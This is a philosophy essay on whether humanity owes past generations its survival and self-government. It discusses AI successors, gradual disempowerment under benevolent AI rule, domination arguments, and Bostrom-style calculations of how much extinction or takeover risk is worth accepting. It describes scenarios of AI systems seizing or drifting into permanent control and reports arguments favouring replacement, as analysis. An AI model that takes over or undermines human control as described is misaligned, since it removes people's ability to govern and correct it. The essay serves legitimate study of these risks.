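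If we could tell whether our machine successors were conscious, would they make past sacrifices worthwhile? Kaczmarek and Beard count benefits that the person who made the sacrifice never imagined. Suppose Jeff still drinks himself to death in four months, but spends those months building a conscious machine that enjoys three hundred happy years. Michael's gift then makes possible far more good than if Jeff had lived soberly for forty years. By this measure, an alien mind with a good life would make the sacrifice as worthwhile as one that had inherited our culture. Only unconscious machines would clearly fail to do so, because nothing would be good for them.

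The worthwhileness argument is therefore a poor defence against Shiller. If artificial creatures would have better lives than ours, and the same resources could support more of them, the argument might even imply that we should make way for them. Kaczmarek and Beard were writing about extinction with no successors, so this extends their view, but it is hard to see how they could resist the extension without giving more weight to what past people hoped for.

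The inheritance argument gives less support to AI successors, because it depends on whom the givers had in mind. Someone who leaves a farm to her descendants probably didn't think about adopted grandchildren, but most families would let them share it. Machines that people had brought up as their own would have a similar claim. Alien minds would have a weaker one, because they would be willing to destroy what the givers wanted to preserve. Unconscious machines could look after human civilisation for ever, but only as caretakers, with nobody inheriting it.

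How the successors came by the inheritance also matters. In many countries a murderer can't inherit from the victim. It would be just as absurd to call an AI that killed everyone our heir, even if it knew every poem we ever wrote. Even a peaceful handover would leave doubt about whether machines could inherit what past people held in trust for others. The suffragettes, for example, went to prison to win the vote for women, and a republic of machines would not serve that purpose even if it governed itself admirably.

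Successors could finish some projects better than others. Successors with alien minds might understand physics far more deeply than we do, which would achieve our aim if it was for somebody to understand nature. But they might also find our questions dull and drop them. Machines that had studied with human teachers would be more likely to continue, and Danaher hopes they would be less distracted than we are. Unconscious machines would leave correct theories that nobody understood. Some projects can't be passed to successors because they are meant to benefit people. Human extinction would eradicate malaria in people, but no doctor who devoted her life to that goal would call it success.

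Scheffler's infertile world is a better test than the asteroid scenario of whether AI successors could sustain the meaning of our present lives. Suppose no more babies will be born, but androids are growing up in people's homes. They argue about our novels, learn the piano and will visit the last people's graves. A historian who had given up on his book might well go back to it, because he would have readers again. A cancer researcher would not go back to her laboratory, since androids don't get cancer. Home brewers could pass on their recipes, but the androids might not enjoy the beer. The historian would probably lose heart again if he found out that the androids felt nothing, and he would gain little from alien minds that never read his book.

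Danaher seems to be right about part of what we value. Machines would have more difficulty continuing the part that depends on human bodies, such as cooking, nursing, dancing and raising babies, and for many people that is the larger part.

### The second death

Günther Anders thought extinction would harm past people in a way that none of these arguments quite captures. Anders was a German-Jewish philosopher who fled Berlin in 1933 and became a mentor to West Germany's anti-nuclear movement in the late 1950s. Pollmann explains in *The Second Death* that after Hiroshima, Anders believed people could for the first time lose the whole past along with the future.

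Writing about the atom bomb in *Commandments in the Atomic Age*, Anders (1957) says that killing the people of today would also destroy the people of the past, because with nobody to remember them there would be "nothing left to remember". In another passage, which Torres quotes, he calls this a "second death", after which everything would be "as if they had never been".

Taken literally, this is false. Caesar crossed the Rubicon, and that will still be true when nobody knows it. And if the second death of being forgotten is a terrible wrong, we have already let most of the dead suffer it. We can name hardly anyone who lived more than two hundred generations ago.

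But forgetting isn't always final while there are people. In 1991, hikers in the Alps found the body of a man who had died more than five thousand years before. Nobody had thought of him for nearly all that time, and now schoolchildren know what he ate on his last day. Extinction would end any chance of the forgotten being remembered again. It would also end the memories that still matter most, those of dead people whose children and friends are alive.

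Hard disks could hold every diary, photograph and parish register, but storing a record of someone isn't remembering her, just as a filing cabinet doesn't remember the people in its files. An unconscious robot that could recite the records would be little better, because it would not be someone, and Anders feared a world with no one who remembers.

Lavazza and Vilaça's copies raise a different problem, even if they are conscious. A robot that has taken over a woman's memories and speaks of her childhood as its own is taking her place rather than remembering her. The mother in Ishiguro's novel might find comfort in a perfect copy of her daughter, but a copy that believed it was the daughter would not mourn her.

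Alien minds could know all about us without remembering us in the way Anders cared about. We know a good deal about trilobites, but it would be odd to say we keep their memory alive. Conquerors have built museums for peoples they destroyed. The exhibits preserve something, but it would be grotesque to tell the victims that the museum made up for their destruction.

Machines that had lived with people could do much better. They could miss particular people, tell stories about them and be ashamed of what some of them did. They might even remember people we have forgotten. A machine could read every surviving parish register, work out who had married whom, and think about a medieval farmer whom nobody had thought about for six hundred years. If extinction deprives the dead of being thought about, these successors could make up for it by thinking about them more than we do.

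The AI researcher at Faggella's symposium claimed much more than this. A model trained on human writing may have picked up our grammar, our arguments and our jokes, but most of the people who ever lived left no writing. The farmer's life has affected the model only as it has affected us, through the long chain of things other people did after her. That is a kind of influence, but the human spirit would live on in the model only if somebody was there to have it.

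### Favouring our own kind

According to Vox, Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 because Musk didn't want digital minds to take over. The charge is that favouring humans merely because they are human is a prejudice like racism. Shiller similarly says that attachment to our own kind leads to well-known biases in favour of our own sex, race or species.

Samuel replies that value is always value to someone, and "we're valuable to us", so there is no cosmic vantage point from which AI could be worth more than humanity. This is a good answer to Faggella, who does seem to judge value from such a vantage point. But conscious machines could also say that they are valuable to themselves, and so could any group that wanted to oppress others. Samuel's argument justifies caring about ourselves but doesn't settle how we may treat everyone else.

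We accept some partiality towards people who are close to us. Parents may spend their savings on their own child's education even when the money would do more for a stranger's child, but they may not steal the stranger's savings. Similarly, people may prefer to have human descendants, and may decline to build a species to replace them, without being entitled to torment or enslave conscious machines that already exist. Unlike racism, which wrongs actual people, declining to create successors wrongs nobody, at least if the No Complainants Claim is true. The charge of speciesism would become much more serious once there were conscious machines with interests of their own.

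Duties to the dead don't seem to depend on species. If Martians had made great sacrifices to drain our marshes and invent our medicines, we would owe them what we owe our human benefactors. But honoring the wishes of the dead could still be speciesist. Courts have struck racial restrictions out of old charitable bequests, because a dead donor's prejudice is no reason to exclude black students. If our ancestors wanted only humans to inherit the earth, perhaps we should ignore that wish too.

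Preferring human heirs need not be prejudice. A man who leaves his house to his grandchildren isn't insulting other people's grandchildren, and most people in the past simply hoped that their families and communities would go on. But that hope would not justify excluding machines that had become members of those families.

In *Eigenism*, Hendrycks (2026) expresses partiality as a formula. On this view, you should value an outcome by multiplying each being's well-being by how connected that being is to you, then adding up the results. Your "pattern" consists of your memories, values, relationships and projects, and another being's connectedness to you is the share of that pattern it carries. If several beings carry the same piece of the pattern, they divide the credit for it.

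Dividing the credit blocks the argument that AI systems should replace us because a vast number of them would have more total well-being. Suppose a trillion identical AI systems are the only carriers of a tenth of a city's pattern, made up of some general knowledge and habits. Each has a connectedness of one-tenth divided by a trillion. If each has a well-being of 50, together they contribute 5, the same as a single one would contribute alone. A utilitarian who counted each system fully would get 50 trillion. Hendrycks accordingly thinks a mayor of Chicago would betray the city by selling its parks to pay for a blissful supercomputer with no connection to it.

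The same arithmetic is less appealing when applied to people. A million villagers who shared nearly all their beliefs and customs would count for little more than a thousand of them, though each would suffer just as much in a famine. The view also doesn't protect humans simply for being human. An AI that had lived with a family for thirty years might carry more of the family's pattern than a farmer on another continent did. Hendrycks welcomes this, and wants AI systems to earn a place in society gradually through shared history. The view gives us a reason to refuse replacement by AIs that have no history with us, but a much weaker reason to refuse replacement by AIs we had raised ourselves.

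Others may think that culture is what has to continue. Sauchelli suggests that later beings might count as our "cultural successors" if they could appreciate and develop what we had made, but applies the phrase to biological descendants. Danaher would extend the idea to machines. Human culture also changes, so a medieval farmer might feel more at home with a machine that knew her hymns than with descendants who have never been inside a church. Samuel concedes that we can't expect people to look the same in a thousand years, let alone a million.

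The farmer is connected to her descendants because each generation brought up the next, argued with it, and had time to pass things on. Machines could join that chain if people brought them up, but not if a company switched on a billion of them over a weekend.

This creates a tension in the case for successors, because the more designers improve their creations, the less those creations may understand the people they came from. Shiller wants to replace us because artificial creatures could be better than us, without our cruelty, biases or ageing bodies. Lavazza and Vilaça would also filter out antisocial tendencies before passing on a person's character. Yet creatures that had never been ill, jealous or afraid of dying might find most of our literature baffling. Danaher sees this danger and would keep artificial offspring close to the human range, but that gives up much of Shiller's reason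 for wanting them.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns goes further in defining humanity as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing", partly because it may matter to us that human bodies are the ones achieving things. Sauchelli objects that she needs to say why kinship with human bodies should move a rational person. Part of the answer may be that people want to see what creatures like themselves can do. That is why they still train for marathons although a motorbike is faster, and watch human chess players although a phone can beat them. This explains why some achievements would lose their point without us, but it wouldn't persuade anyone who had stopped caring about creatures like us.

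Almost all the arguments for AI successors are compatible with keeping humans too. Danaher's two kinds of offspring could live side by side, and Lavazza and Vilaça's robots could stay switched off. If humans remained and we turned out to be wrong about the machines being conscious, there would still be people to inherit, remember and try again. Shiller's argument is the exception, because it holds that humans use resources that happier creatures could have. But even Shiller would allow a token number of humans to remain in small communities for the sake of diversity. They could still tend graves and read old books, though the machines would decide how much land they kept.

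## Comfortable people who no longer decide

People could lose control of the future without dying out or becoming poor. Eight billion healthy people could have plenty of money and free time while AI systems run the economy, the state and most of the culture. They could raise children, study mathematics and visit their parents' graves, but they couldn't change where their society is heading. An argument based on how well people live gives little reason to object to this. If the dead give us a reason to keep control, that reason should apply in this case.

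### How it could happen without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gradual Disempowerment* how a society could lose control without any AI system seeking power. They think economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't work without human labour and thought. That dependence gives them an incentive to keep people fed, educated and reasonably content. It is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived in a society without it.

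For over a century, about 60% of American GDP has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas work for wages, and because she earns wages too. If AI systems could do nearly all of this work more cheaply, a firm that kept people checking every decision would lose business to one that didn't. Young people would stop training for jobs they expected to disappear. As wages dwindled, companies would have less reason to make what people wanted.

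Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on oil revenue and similar income and can take less notice of their citizens. A government that taxed AI companies and used machines as police could take even less notice. It might still hold elections, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, and other AI systems would draft and enforce them.

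Culture has depended on people too. Ideas that ruined the communities that held them have tended to disappear with those communities. If AI systems produced most songs, stories and news, increasingly for each other, an idea could spread widely without doing people any good.

Attempts to repair one of these systems can weaken another. A government could replace lost wages with regular payments, but people would then rely for money on a state that no longer needed them. All of this could happen without anyone planning it, as a manager cuts costs, a minister tries to keep up with a rival country, and a lonely man finds an AI companion that never loses patience with him.

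Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but have less and less influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. They doubt that people would stay comfortable, because AI systems could outbid them for land and energy. Entertainment might cost almost nothing while food and housing became unaffordable. Owning shares in AI companies might not help for long. The English aristocracy owned most of the land and still lost power to industrialists.

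This is a serious worry, since people are safer when others need them than when they rely on goodwill. But it is a forecast about welfare and could be wrong. To find out whether anything else is at stake, we have to suppose the comfort is permanent.

### What these people have lost

Bales writes about AI systems that seize power, but the paper's three forms of disempowerment can also help describe gradual drift. The first, disenfranchisement, is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation, and it applies to the comfortable people. The second, incapacitation, is the loss of the capacity to build a good life, with food, shelter, friends and something worthwhile to do. The comfortable people are assumed to still have that capacity.

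They might not keep it, even under rulers who meant well. *When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI that always acts in humanity's best interests and always knows better than we do what we should eat, whom to date and how to vote. People who ignored its advice would do worse, so they would stop deciding for themselves and eventually forget how. Krook compares this to a conservatorship, in which a court appoints a guardian for someone who can't manage their own affairs. People in that position would be incapacitated, even if it felt pleasant. But rulers who cared about people could leave private life alone, so let's suppose they do.

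It is harder to say whether the third form, domination, applies. Bales defines it as illegitimate power over others, and power over others as the ability to get them to do what they otherwise wouldn't. A basketball coach has such power, deciding how the players train and who plays where, but it is legitimate because the players have agreed to it and it is for their benefit, so the coach doesn't disempower them. If power is legitimate whenever it benefits the people subject to it, benevolent AI rulers don't dominate anyone.

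Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that a superintelligent AI would dominate us even if it benefited us, just as "the pets of kind owners are still pets". He draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices as it pleases, even if it never does. Citizens can be free under a powerful government only if they can contest what it does and, in the last resort, overthrow it. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligent AI, so even if we knew it would never want to hurt us, our safety would depend entirely on what it happened to want.

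The example of the basketball coach helps show why Sparrow is probably right. Players can leave the team or ask the club to find another coach. If they and their children had to play for the same coach all their lives, we would describe the arrangement differently, even if they won every game.

### The suffragette's complaint

Some past people suffered to win the say in government that the comfortable people have lost. In 1839 soldiers shot dead about twenty Chartists at Newport in Wales, and prison authorities later force-fed suffragettes who went on hunger strike. Permanent AI rule would undo what the Chartists and suffragettes achieved. It would not undo every past sacrifice, though. AI rulers could keep smallpox from returning at least as well as any health ministry, so the people who eradicated it would have no complaint.

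The abolitionists are a harder case because the comfortable people are not slaves in the ordinary sense. Nobody sells their children or whips them for working slowly, and most of what the abolitionists fought for would survive. Krook still compares people under a benevolent AI to the "happy slaves" of pro-slavery propaganda. The Southern writer George Fitzhugh claimed in 1857 that slaves were the happiest people in the world. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, had written in 1845 that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy.

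Douglass was right that the slaves were miserable. That shows Fitzhugh had his facts wrong, but it doesn't help us judge the case of people who really are doing well. The relevant abolitionist argument is that slavery would have been wrong even if every slave had been content. It counts against even a kind master, and it seems to count against kind machines too, though perhaps less strongly if the machines, unlike the master, take nothing from the people they rule.

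The worthwhileness argument, on which we wrong past people by wasting the good their sacrifices made possible, could favour handing over power to AI. Suppose a suffragette called Edith ruined her health in prison and died ten years early. The million people who now live in her city will live to ninety on average if they go on governing themselves, but to 120, just as happily, if they permanently hand over government to AI systems. Handing over would add thirty million years of good life, and they would lose only a vote that, by this measure, has no value in itself. If those years count towards what Edith achieved, the handover makes her sacrifice more worthwhile, and people who insisted on keeping the vote might even be wronging her.

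Comfort doesn't make up for losing the power to decide. James Mill argued in 1820 that women didn't need the vote because their fathers or husbands would look after their interests. The suffragettes would have rejected this argument even if every husband had been kind, and a benevolent AI that made people's decisions for them would put them in much the same position as a woman with a kind husband and no vote.

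### Can the account avoid this result?

Kaczmarek and Beard don't discuss disempowerment, but one of their replies applies here without amendment. They argue that only good that a sacrifice helped to bring about can make it more worthwhile. If a man gives a park a bench and the council later builds a hospital across the road, the hospital doesn't make his gift any more worthwhile. Edith helped women to get the vote, but she didn't help to build the AI systems, so the thirty million years don't make her sacrifice any more worthwhile.

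This reply works for Edith if votes for women did nothing to bring about the AI systems, but it doesn't work for the dead in general. Miners, doctors and people who went hungry to keep a child in school all contributed to the science and wealth that made AI possible. The good that AI rulers could do would therefore be partly due to them, just as Jeff's cancer cure would have been partly due to Michael. These people far outnumber the suffragettes, so if we count the complaints of the dead on this account, most may be against humans keeping control.

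Counting self-government as part of a good life doesn't help much either, because enough extra health or happiness could outweigh its loss, as could happen with Jeff under his sister's control. Obligations to the dead would also add little to the argument, since self-government would already matter for the sake of the people who had it.

A more thorough amendment would require beneficiaries to promote the kind of good their benefactor was trying to achieve, as long as it was worth achieving. Thirty extra years would then not meet the obligation to Edith, who wanted women to have a share in decisions about their own lives.

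This amendment would bring back some of the benefactor's wishes, which Kaczmarek and Beard deliberately leave out of their account. It would also exclude benefits that nobody had foreseen, so the farmer who cleared a field for her grandchildren would no longer have a complaint about human extinction eight centuries later. The argument would become stronger against disempowerment but much weaker against extinction, which is what they designed it for.

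Someone would also have to decide how to describe Edith's aim. If she wanted women to be able to put a ballot paper in a box, AI rulers could satisfy her by holding elections that decided nothing. If she wanted women to be better off, they would satisfy her easily. The most natural description lies between these two, but the argument now depends on choosing it.

A smaller change is to leave the account as it is and add a second duty not to undo, without a strong reason, what someone sacrificed a great deal to achieve. Suppose villagers spend ten years building a footbridge by hand. Their grandchildren needn't extend it, but they shouldn't knock it down just to avoid painting it. A permanent handover would undo what Edith achieved. The farmer and the doctor would still have whatever complaints they had before.

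The second duty also has a problem, because the two duties can conflict. The doctor's sacrifice would count in favour of a handover that cured more diseases, while Edith's would count against it, and neither duty includes a way to compare them. The duty not to undo also has to be limited to worthwhile achievements, or it would protect everything that slaveholders made great sacrifices to build. Even so, it seems the best of these options. It fits the ordinary thought that destroying what someone worked for is worse than failing to add to it, while allowing that a good enough reason could justify the destruction.

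### Inheritance, unfinished work and later people

Benevolent rulers are less of a problem for the inheritance argument, because it already depends on what particular people left in trust and for whom. Gradual disempowerment does make the duty easier to neglect, because parliaments, courts and elections could all survive and each generation could believe that it had passed on what it received. But these institutions would not be much of an inheritance if people could no longer use them to make decisions.

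Some unfinished work could go on as before. Kulveit and colleagues compare humans in an AI-run culture to Indigenous peoples in North America today. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate traditional art and share it more widely, yet their cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live. Similarly, human poetry and mathematics might flourish while having almost no effect on what happened in the world. This lack of influence would matter little to an astronomer who wanted people to understand the stars, but a great deal to someone whose unfinished project was a society in which everybody had a say.

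Scheffler's conjecture gives only limited support to the argument here. Later people would exist, care about things and read what we wrote, so most activities that depend on having successors would still have a point. The exceptions are activities that aim to change how people run things. A woman who campaigns for better prisons, for example, may be content for others to finish the job in fifty years. But if AI rulers will settle the matter by then without listening to anybody, she has less reason to persuade her neighbours, even if the rulers do what she wanted.

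### "Most people never steered history either"

For most of history, most people had no say in government, and nobody controlled the direction of civilisation as a whole. A medieval serf, for example, had no influence over the decision to launch a crusade. If our ancestors lived and died without control, it is hard to see how we would let them down by doing the same in much greater comfort.

Even harsh rulers needed the people they ruled. Kulveit and colleagues point out that totalitarian states need humans to staff their security services, and that the threat of an uprising or a coup restrains rulers who face no elections. In 1381 English peasants rebelled against a poll tax. They lost, and many of them died, but the government gave up the tax. Serfs had a little power and their descendants were able to get more, but nobody's descendants could do so under permanent AI rule.

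A duty to some of the dead doesn't depend on all of them having wanted the same thing. If ten people pay for a hospital and one gives his money for a children's ward, the others may not mind what happens to the ward, but their indifference doesn't cancel his claim. But this leaves us with a duty to only a minority of the dead. A serf who saw these comfortable people choosing where to live and whom to marry might think they had far more control over their lives than he ever had.

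Many people in the past also believed that a god or gods governed history, and were glad of it. They would not obviously have objected to a wise and powerful ruler whom they could not remove. No historian or theologian seems to have applied this to AI, but Luck (2024) makes a related argument in *Freedom, AI and God*. If, as Sparrow argues, we should not want a friendly AI to exist because it would dominate us, then we should not want God to exist either, because God could interfere in our choices as he pleased and nobody could overthrow him. Anyone who would be pleased to learn that God exists must therefore reject some part of Sparrow's argument.

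Believers can distinguish rule by God from rule by AI, however. Many think that God made them and has a right to rule them, whereas people would have made the AI. In the Bible, the Israelites were punished for worshipping a golden calf they had made themselves. A devout medieval farmer might have been more horrified by AI rule than a modern atheist would be. We can safely conclude only that hopes about who should steer history varied a great deal, so an argument that relies on what our ancestors in general wanted won't support human control.

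### Control of what?

A defender of AI rule might say that the comfortable people haven't lost control, because they have everything they care about. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, where they define control as the ability to set goals that are attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. On this definition, control depends on whether people can do what they want, such as eating well and enjoying each other's company, and not on whether they can dictate what other things do. Humanity might therefore keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems.

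This seems right but incomplete. You can control your medical treatment without knowing how to operate, if you can refuse the operation or change surgeons. But Chin and colleagues also require people to be able to set goals and change them. The comfortable people get good things that the AI systems have chosen for them. If they decided they wanted a smaller economy and more forests, nothing would happen unless the AI systems agreed. They control their gardens and friendships but not their civilisation. Chin and colleagues allow for this, since they treat control as something people can have at one level and lack at another.

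In *A new control problem?*, Nyholm (2022) similarly distinguishes direct from indirect control. A driver controls a car directly, while a passenger with an obliging chauffeur controls it indirectly by saying where to go. The dead who fought for self-government have no reason to object to chauffeurs, but they would have reason to object to one who ignored what everyone said and drove them wherever they would be happiest.

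Nyholm mainly argues that control isn't always good. Controlling yourself is usually a virtue, but controlling another person completely is wrong. He thinks there may be something bad even about wanting complete control over a robot that merely looks and acts like a person, because of what the robot represents. If AI systems became conscious, keeping them under human control could be a real wrong, and it would be awkward to defend that control by citing what we owe the abolitionists, since they fought against slavery.

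But people can govern themselves without owning anyone. The Chartists wanted a share in power, not servants. Their principle that those who live under the laws should help to make them might even require us to share power with conscious machines. Bales notes that if AI systems had moral status and greatly outnumbered us, it might be just for them to have most of the influence. It wouldn't follow that we should create them. A town may owe every resident a vote without having any duty to build houses for a million newcomers who will outvote the current residents.

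### Handing over by choice

The comfortable people described so far may have drifted into their situation. Suppose instead that they debate for years whether to let AI systems govern, and then vote freely to allow it, on the understanding that they can vote again whenever they like.

This would not seem to wrong the dead. The suffragettes fought for women to have the vote, not for them to use it in a particular way, and a woman who stays at home on polling day does not wrong Edith. A self-governing people can try out government by AI, and doing so would not be permanent disempowerment as Sienicki and Sienicki define it, since people could still take the power back.

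A handover that is freely chosen but irreversible is different. John Stuart Mill thought that a person's freedom did not include the freedom to sell himself into slavery, because he would be giving up what justified letting him choose. A generation that handed over power permanently would also be choosing for everyone who came after it. It would have used Edith's gift to prevent anyone from using it again. Everybody's agreement might weaken her complaint but would not remove it.

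Even if the law allowed people to reverse a handover, it could be permanent in practice. After sixty years, perhaps nobody would know how to run a power grid or draw up a budget. People might no longer have jobs to strike from or taxes to refuse. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that a country that gives up the economic benefits of AI to protect its people's influence could fall behind countries that don't, so taking power back might mean becoming poor and weak.

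A generation that wanted to leave its grandchildren a real choice would have to do more than write one into the constitution. It could keep training human officials, let some regions govern themselves without AI, and make the arrangement lapse every ten years unless people renewed it. If the grandchildren kept renewing it in those conditions, Edith would have no complaint. If the first generation did none of this, it would be risking something that other people had gone to prison for. That might wrong the dead even if things turned out well, just as risking nuclear war over a trivial dispute might.

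Gradual disempowerment happens without even a careless vote. People choose cheaper coffee, better medical advice and more patient company, and they may choose each freely. But they haven't thereby agreed to the end of self-government, just as drivers who each take the quickest route haven't agreed to the traffic jam that results.

### What the living can claim for themselves

People under AI rule could also object on their own behalf, regardless of what they owe the dead. In a country whose past generations always lived contentedly under kings and did nothing to win a say in government, a permanent takeover by AI systems would undo nobody's sacrifice. Its citizens could still complain of domination just as much as the citizens of a country with a long history of revolutions.

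Luck doubts that this claim is always strong. He describes a future in which people have grown decadent and fearful and decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their life of luxury. In one version, their AI can't act against their interests, and they destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In another, the AI stops them. The second future is clearly better, so Luck concludes that we should want only as much freedom as would still let something dominate us for the right reasons. He mentions the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents have to dominate their children to some extent to bring them up well.

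Luck is right that freedom isn't worth an atrocity. But his example only supports giving an AI the power to stop people from doing something monstrous, which is much less than the power to decide everything. We let judges block some laws without asking them to write the rest. Parents are a poor model for permanent rule because their authority is supposed to end when their children grow up. Luck himself is not very confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to have such power.

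Krook goes to the other extreme and argues that no reward could make up for the loss of autonomy. But people often give up some autonomy for rewards, for example when they join the army or enter a monastery. Krook's view is more plausible if it concerns losing all autonomy forever, but the comfortable people still run their private lives. Their claim to govern themselves has considerable weight, though other considerations could in principle outweigh it.

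The claims of the living and the dead usually support the same conclusion, and those of the living are stronger because they have to live with being denied a say. The claims of the dead make a difference mainly when the living are happy to give up their own, because the living can't also waive what they owe to the dead.

Even then, later generations may have a better complaint than she does. Because of the non-identity problem, most of them can't say that the handover left them worse off, but they can complain of domination without having been made worse off. A child born into slavery can object to being a slave even if her parents would never have met had they been free. Similarly, people born under rulers they can't remove could object to their position, and to the generation that put them in it, while admitting that they owe their lives to the handover. If these later generations would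 all gladly have agreed to the handover, only Edith and people like her would be left to object, and their objection would have to be weighed against thirty more years of healthy life for everyone.

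## Longer lives now against humanity's future: longtermist priorities

Suppose we discover how to live for a thousand years, but the method leaves us unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and humanity ends when they die. Parfit asked whether this would be bad, and whether they would have acted wrongly.

Some pessimists say no, because most lives contain so much suffering that it is wrong to start new ones. Parfit found this fairly plausible for earlier centuries, but thought our successors would be able to prevent most suffering. Some optimists also say no, although they think most lives are worth living. They believe that an outcome can't be worse, or an act wrong, if it is worse for no one.

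Parfit used the case of Clare to argue against both principles. If she conceives now, her child will live to forty, but if she waits two months, she will have a different child who will live to eighty. Conceiving now is worse for no one, since the first child would otherwise never have existed, yet most people think Clare should wait. This is a good objection, but it doesn't settle the thousand-year case, because Clare will have one child either way, whereas the long-lived generation is choosing between later people and none. Parfit admitted that choosing whether there will be later people at all was a harder question. His answer relied on how much our successors could achieve in the next million or billion years.

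A total utilitarian, who wants the greatest possible sum of well-being, can assess the choice by counting years of life. Eight billion people living a thousand years each would live eight trillion years in total. A steady population of eight billion with ordinary lifespans would live the same total over a thousand years. If those years are equally happy, the choice makes no difference to total well-being in the first millennium, but it gives up all the well-being that later generations would have had. A total utilitarian should therefore approve only if humanity would otherwise have died out within about a thousand years.

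A duty to the dead also counts against the choice, but these people are getting something worthwhile in return. To keep the old way of life, each would have to give up more than nine hundred years, while a soldier who died at twenty gave up perhaps fifty. Under Kaczmarek and Beard's limit on sacrifice, the duty could not require this of anyone. It could at most require the generation to look for a few million volunteers who preferred children to long lives.

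### Faster AI for people alive now

AI may offer a similar choice, except that humanity's end would be a risk rather than a certainty. Matthew Barnett, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, thinks the benefits to people alive now can justify some of that risk. His *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* compares total utilitarianism with concern for preserving the human species and concern for people who exist now. He thinks a long delay to make AI safer is clearly good only if the aim is to preserve the species, and he doesn't share that aim.

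Barnett's argument is mainly about medicine. If advanced AI could cure diseases and slow ageing, people it could have saved would die with every year of delay. Barnett agrees that human extinction would be terrible, because it would kill eight billion people. But he denies that it would destroy nearly all future value, since AI systems might go on to build a flourishing civilisation. He thinks speeding up makes sense for people alive today if they put the risk of extinction fairly low, say below 15%, but that delay would be rational if they put it above 50%.

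He also points out that people save very little for distant descendants, which suggests they don't care about humanity's future much more than about themselves. That is weak evidence, because an individual's savings hardly affect whether humanity survives. A woman who leaves nothing to her great-great-grandchildren might still vote against risking humanity's future for ten more years of life.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculates how building superintelligence would affect the life expectancy of people alive today. He compares it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, but they could expect about 1,400 if superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life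 expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%.

In this simple model, the choice is now or never. Bostrom's next model allows for waiting while researchers make the system safer. Let *m* be the yearly death rate before the launch, *n* the rate after a successful launch, and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. By his formula, waiting is worthwhile until the risk has fallen to (*m* − *n*)/(*m* + *r*). Bostrom sets *m* at 2.5% and *n* at about 0.07%. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, people should launch once the risk is down to about 19%. They would wait eight months if the risk started at 20%, and about nine years if it started at 50%.

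These waits are probably too short, because they assume that 2.5% of people die each year. That rate gives a life expectancy of 40 years, but the current rate is much lower. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, less than 0.8% of the population. Under the formula, a death rate of 0.8% means waiting until the risk falls to about 6%. Starting from 20%, that would take nearly eleven years, or somewhat less if we account for today's population ageing. Even someone who cares only about existing people may therefore have good reason to be patient.

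In Bostrom's more elaborate models, the best course is often to move quickly until the technology exists and then pause for some months or a few years before using it fully, because researchers can learn most from testing the real system. He summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He says that none of this implies a particular policy, and he leaves the interests of possible future generations for later work. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström nevertheless reads the paper as mostly in favour of rushing, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

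Bostrom's figure of 97% is for extinction. He adds that the tolerable probability of launching a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with ours, might be "plausibly as high as 100%", because people might survive it. If only length and quality of life matter, people who permanently lose control but live comfortably may be no worse off. A duty to the dead could make the most difference in that case.

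### One year sooner

Suppose a government can let the developers of a powerful AI system go ahead now or make them wait a year. Going ahead would save 40 million of the 62 million people who would otherwise die in that year. It would also add 0.2 percentage points to the probability that humanity permanently loses control. All of these figures except the 62 million deaths are invented. In this example, each life counts equally, whether it is saved, lost or never lived.

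Suppose first that losing control means everyone dies. Someone who counts only existing people compares 40 million lives saved with a one-in-500 chance of losing eight billion, which is an expected loss of 16 million. By that count, going ahead is better by 24 million lives, and it would stay better as long as the added risk was below 0.5%.

A total utilitarian also counts the people who would have lived later. Carl Sagan estimated that there could be 500 trillion of them, so a one-in-500 chance of losing them is an expected loss of a trillion lives. That is 25,000 times the number of lives saved by not waiting, so a total utilitarian would wait. A year's delay might shorten the future by a year, but that is only a ten-millionth of the ten million years Sagan assumed.

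We can add a duty to the dead to the view that counts only existing people. Let *D* be the number of lives it would be right to give up if we would otherwise be certain to fail in that duty. Waiting is better only if (8 billion + *D*)/500 is more than 40 million, so *D* must be more than 12 billion, or one and a half times the number of people now alive.

If people would survive the loss of control in comfort, the eight billion deaths drop out of the calculation and *D* has to be more than 20 billion. We should also count what the living would lose. If permanently losing their say in government were as bad for each of them as a one-in-ten chance of death, the total loss would equal 800 million deaths, and *D* would still have to be more than 19.2 billion.

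If going ahead adds a larger risk, a much weaker duty is enough to justify waiting. The table gives the value of *D* above which waiting is better. It leaves out living people's own claim to govern themselves.

| Added chance of losing control | *D* if everyone dies | *D* if everyone lives on in comfort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 12 billion | 20 billion |
| 0.5% | 0 | 8 billion |
| 1% | Waiting is better anyway | 4 billion |
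| 5% | Waiting is better anyway | 800 million |
| 20% | Waiting is better anyway | 200 million |

One way to judge which values of *D* are believable is to ask whether people would accept a billion deaths to prevent an otherwise certain but comfortable loss of control. Few would do so purely for the sake of the suffragettes. People have accepted terrible losses to resist conquest, but mainly for their own freedom and their children's. If *D* is 200 million, which still seems high, the duty changes the choice only when moving a year sooner raises the risk of a takeover by at least 20 percentage points. If a takeover is just as likely after a year's wait, the duty gives no reason to wait.

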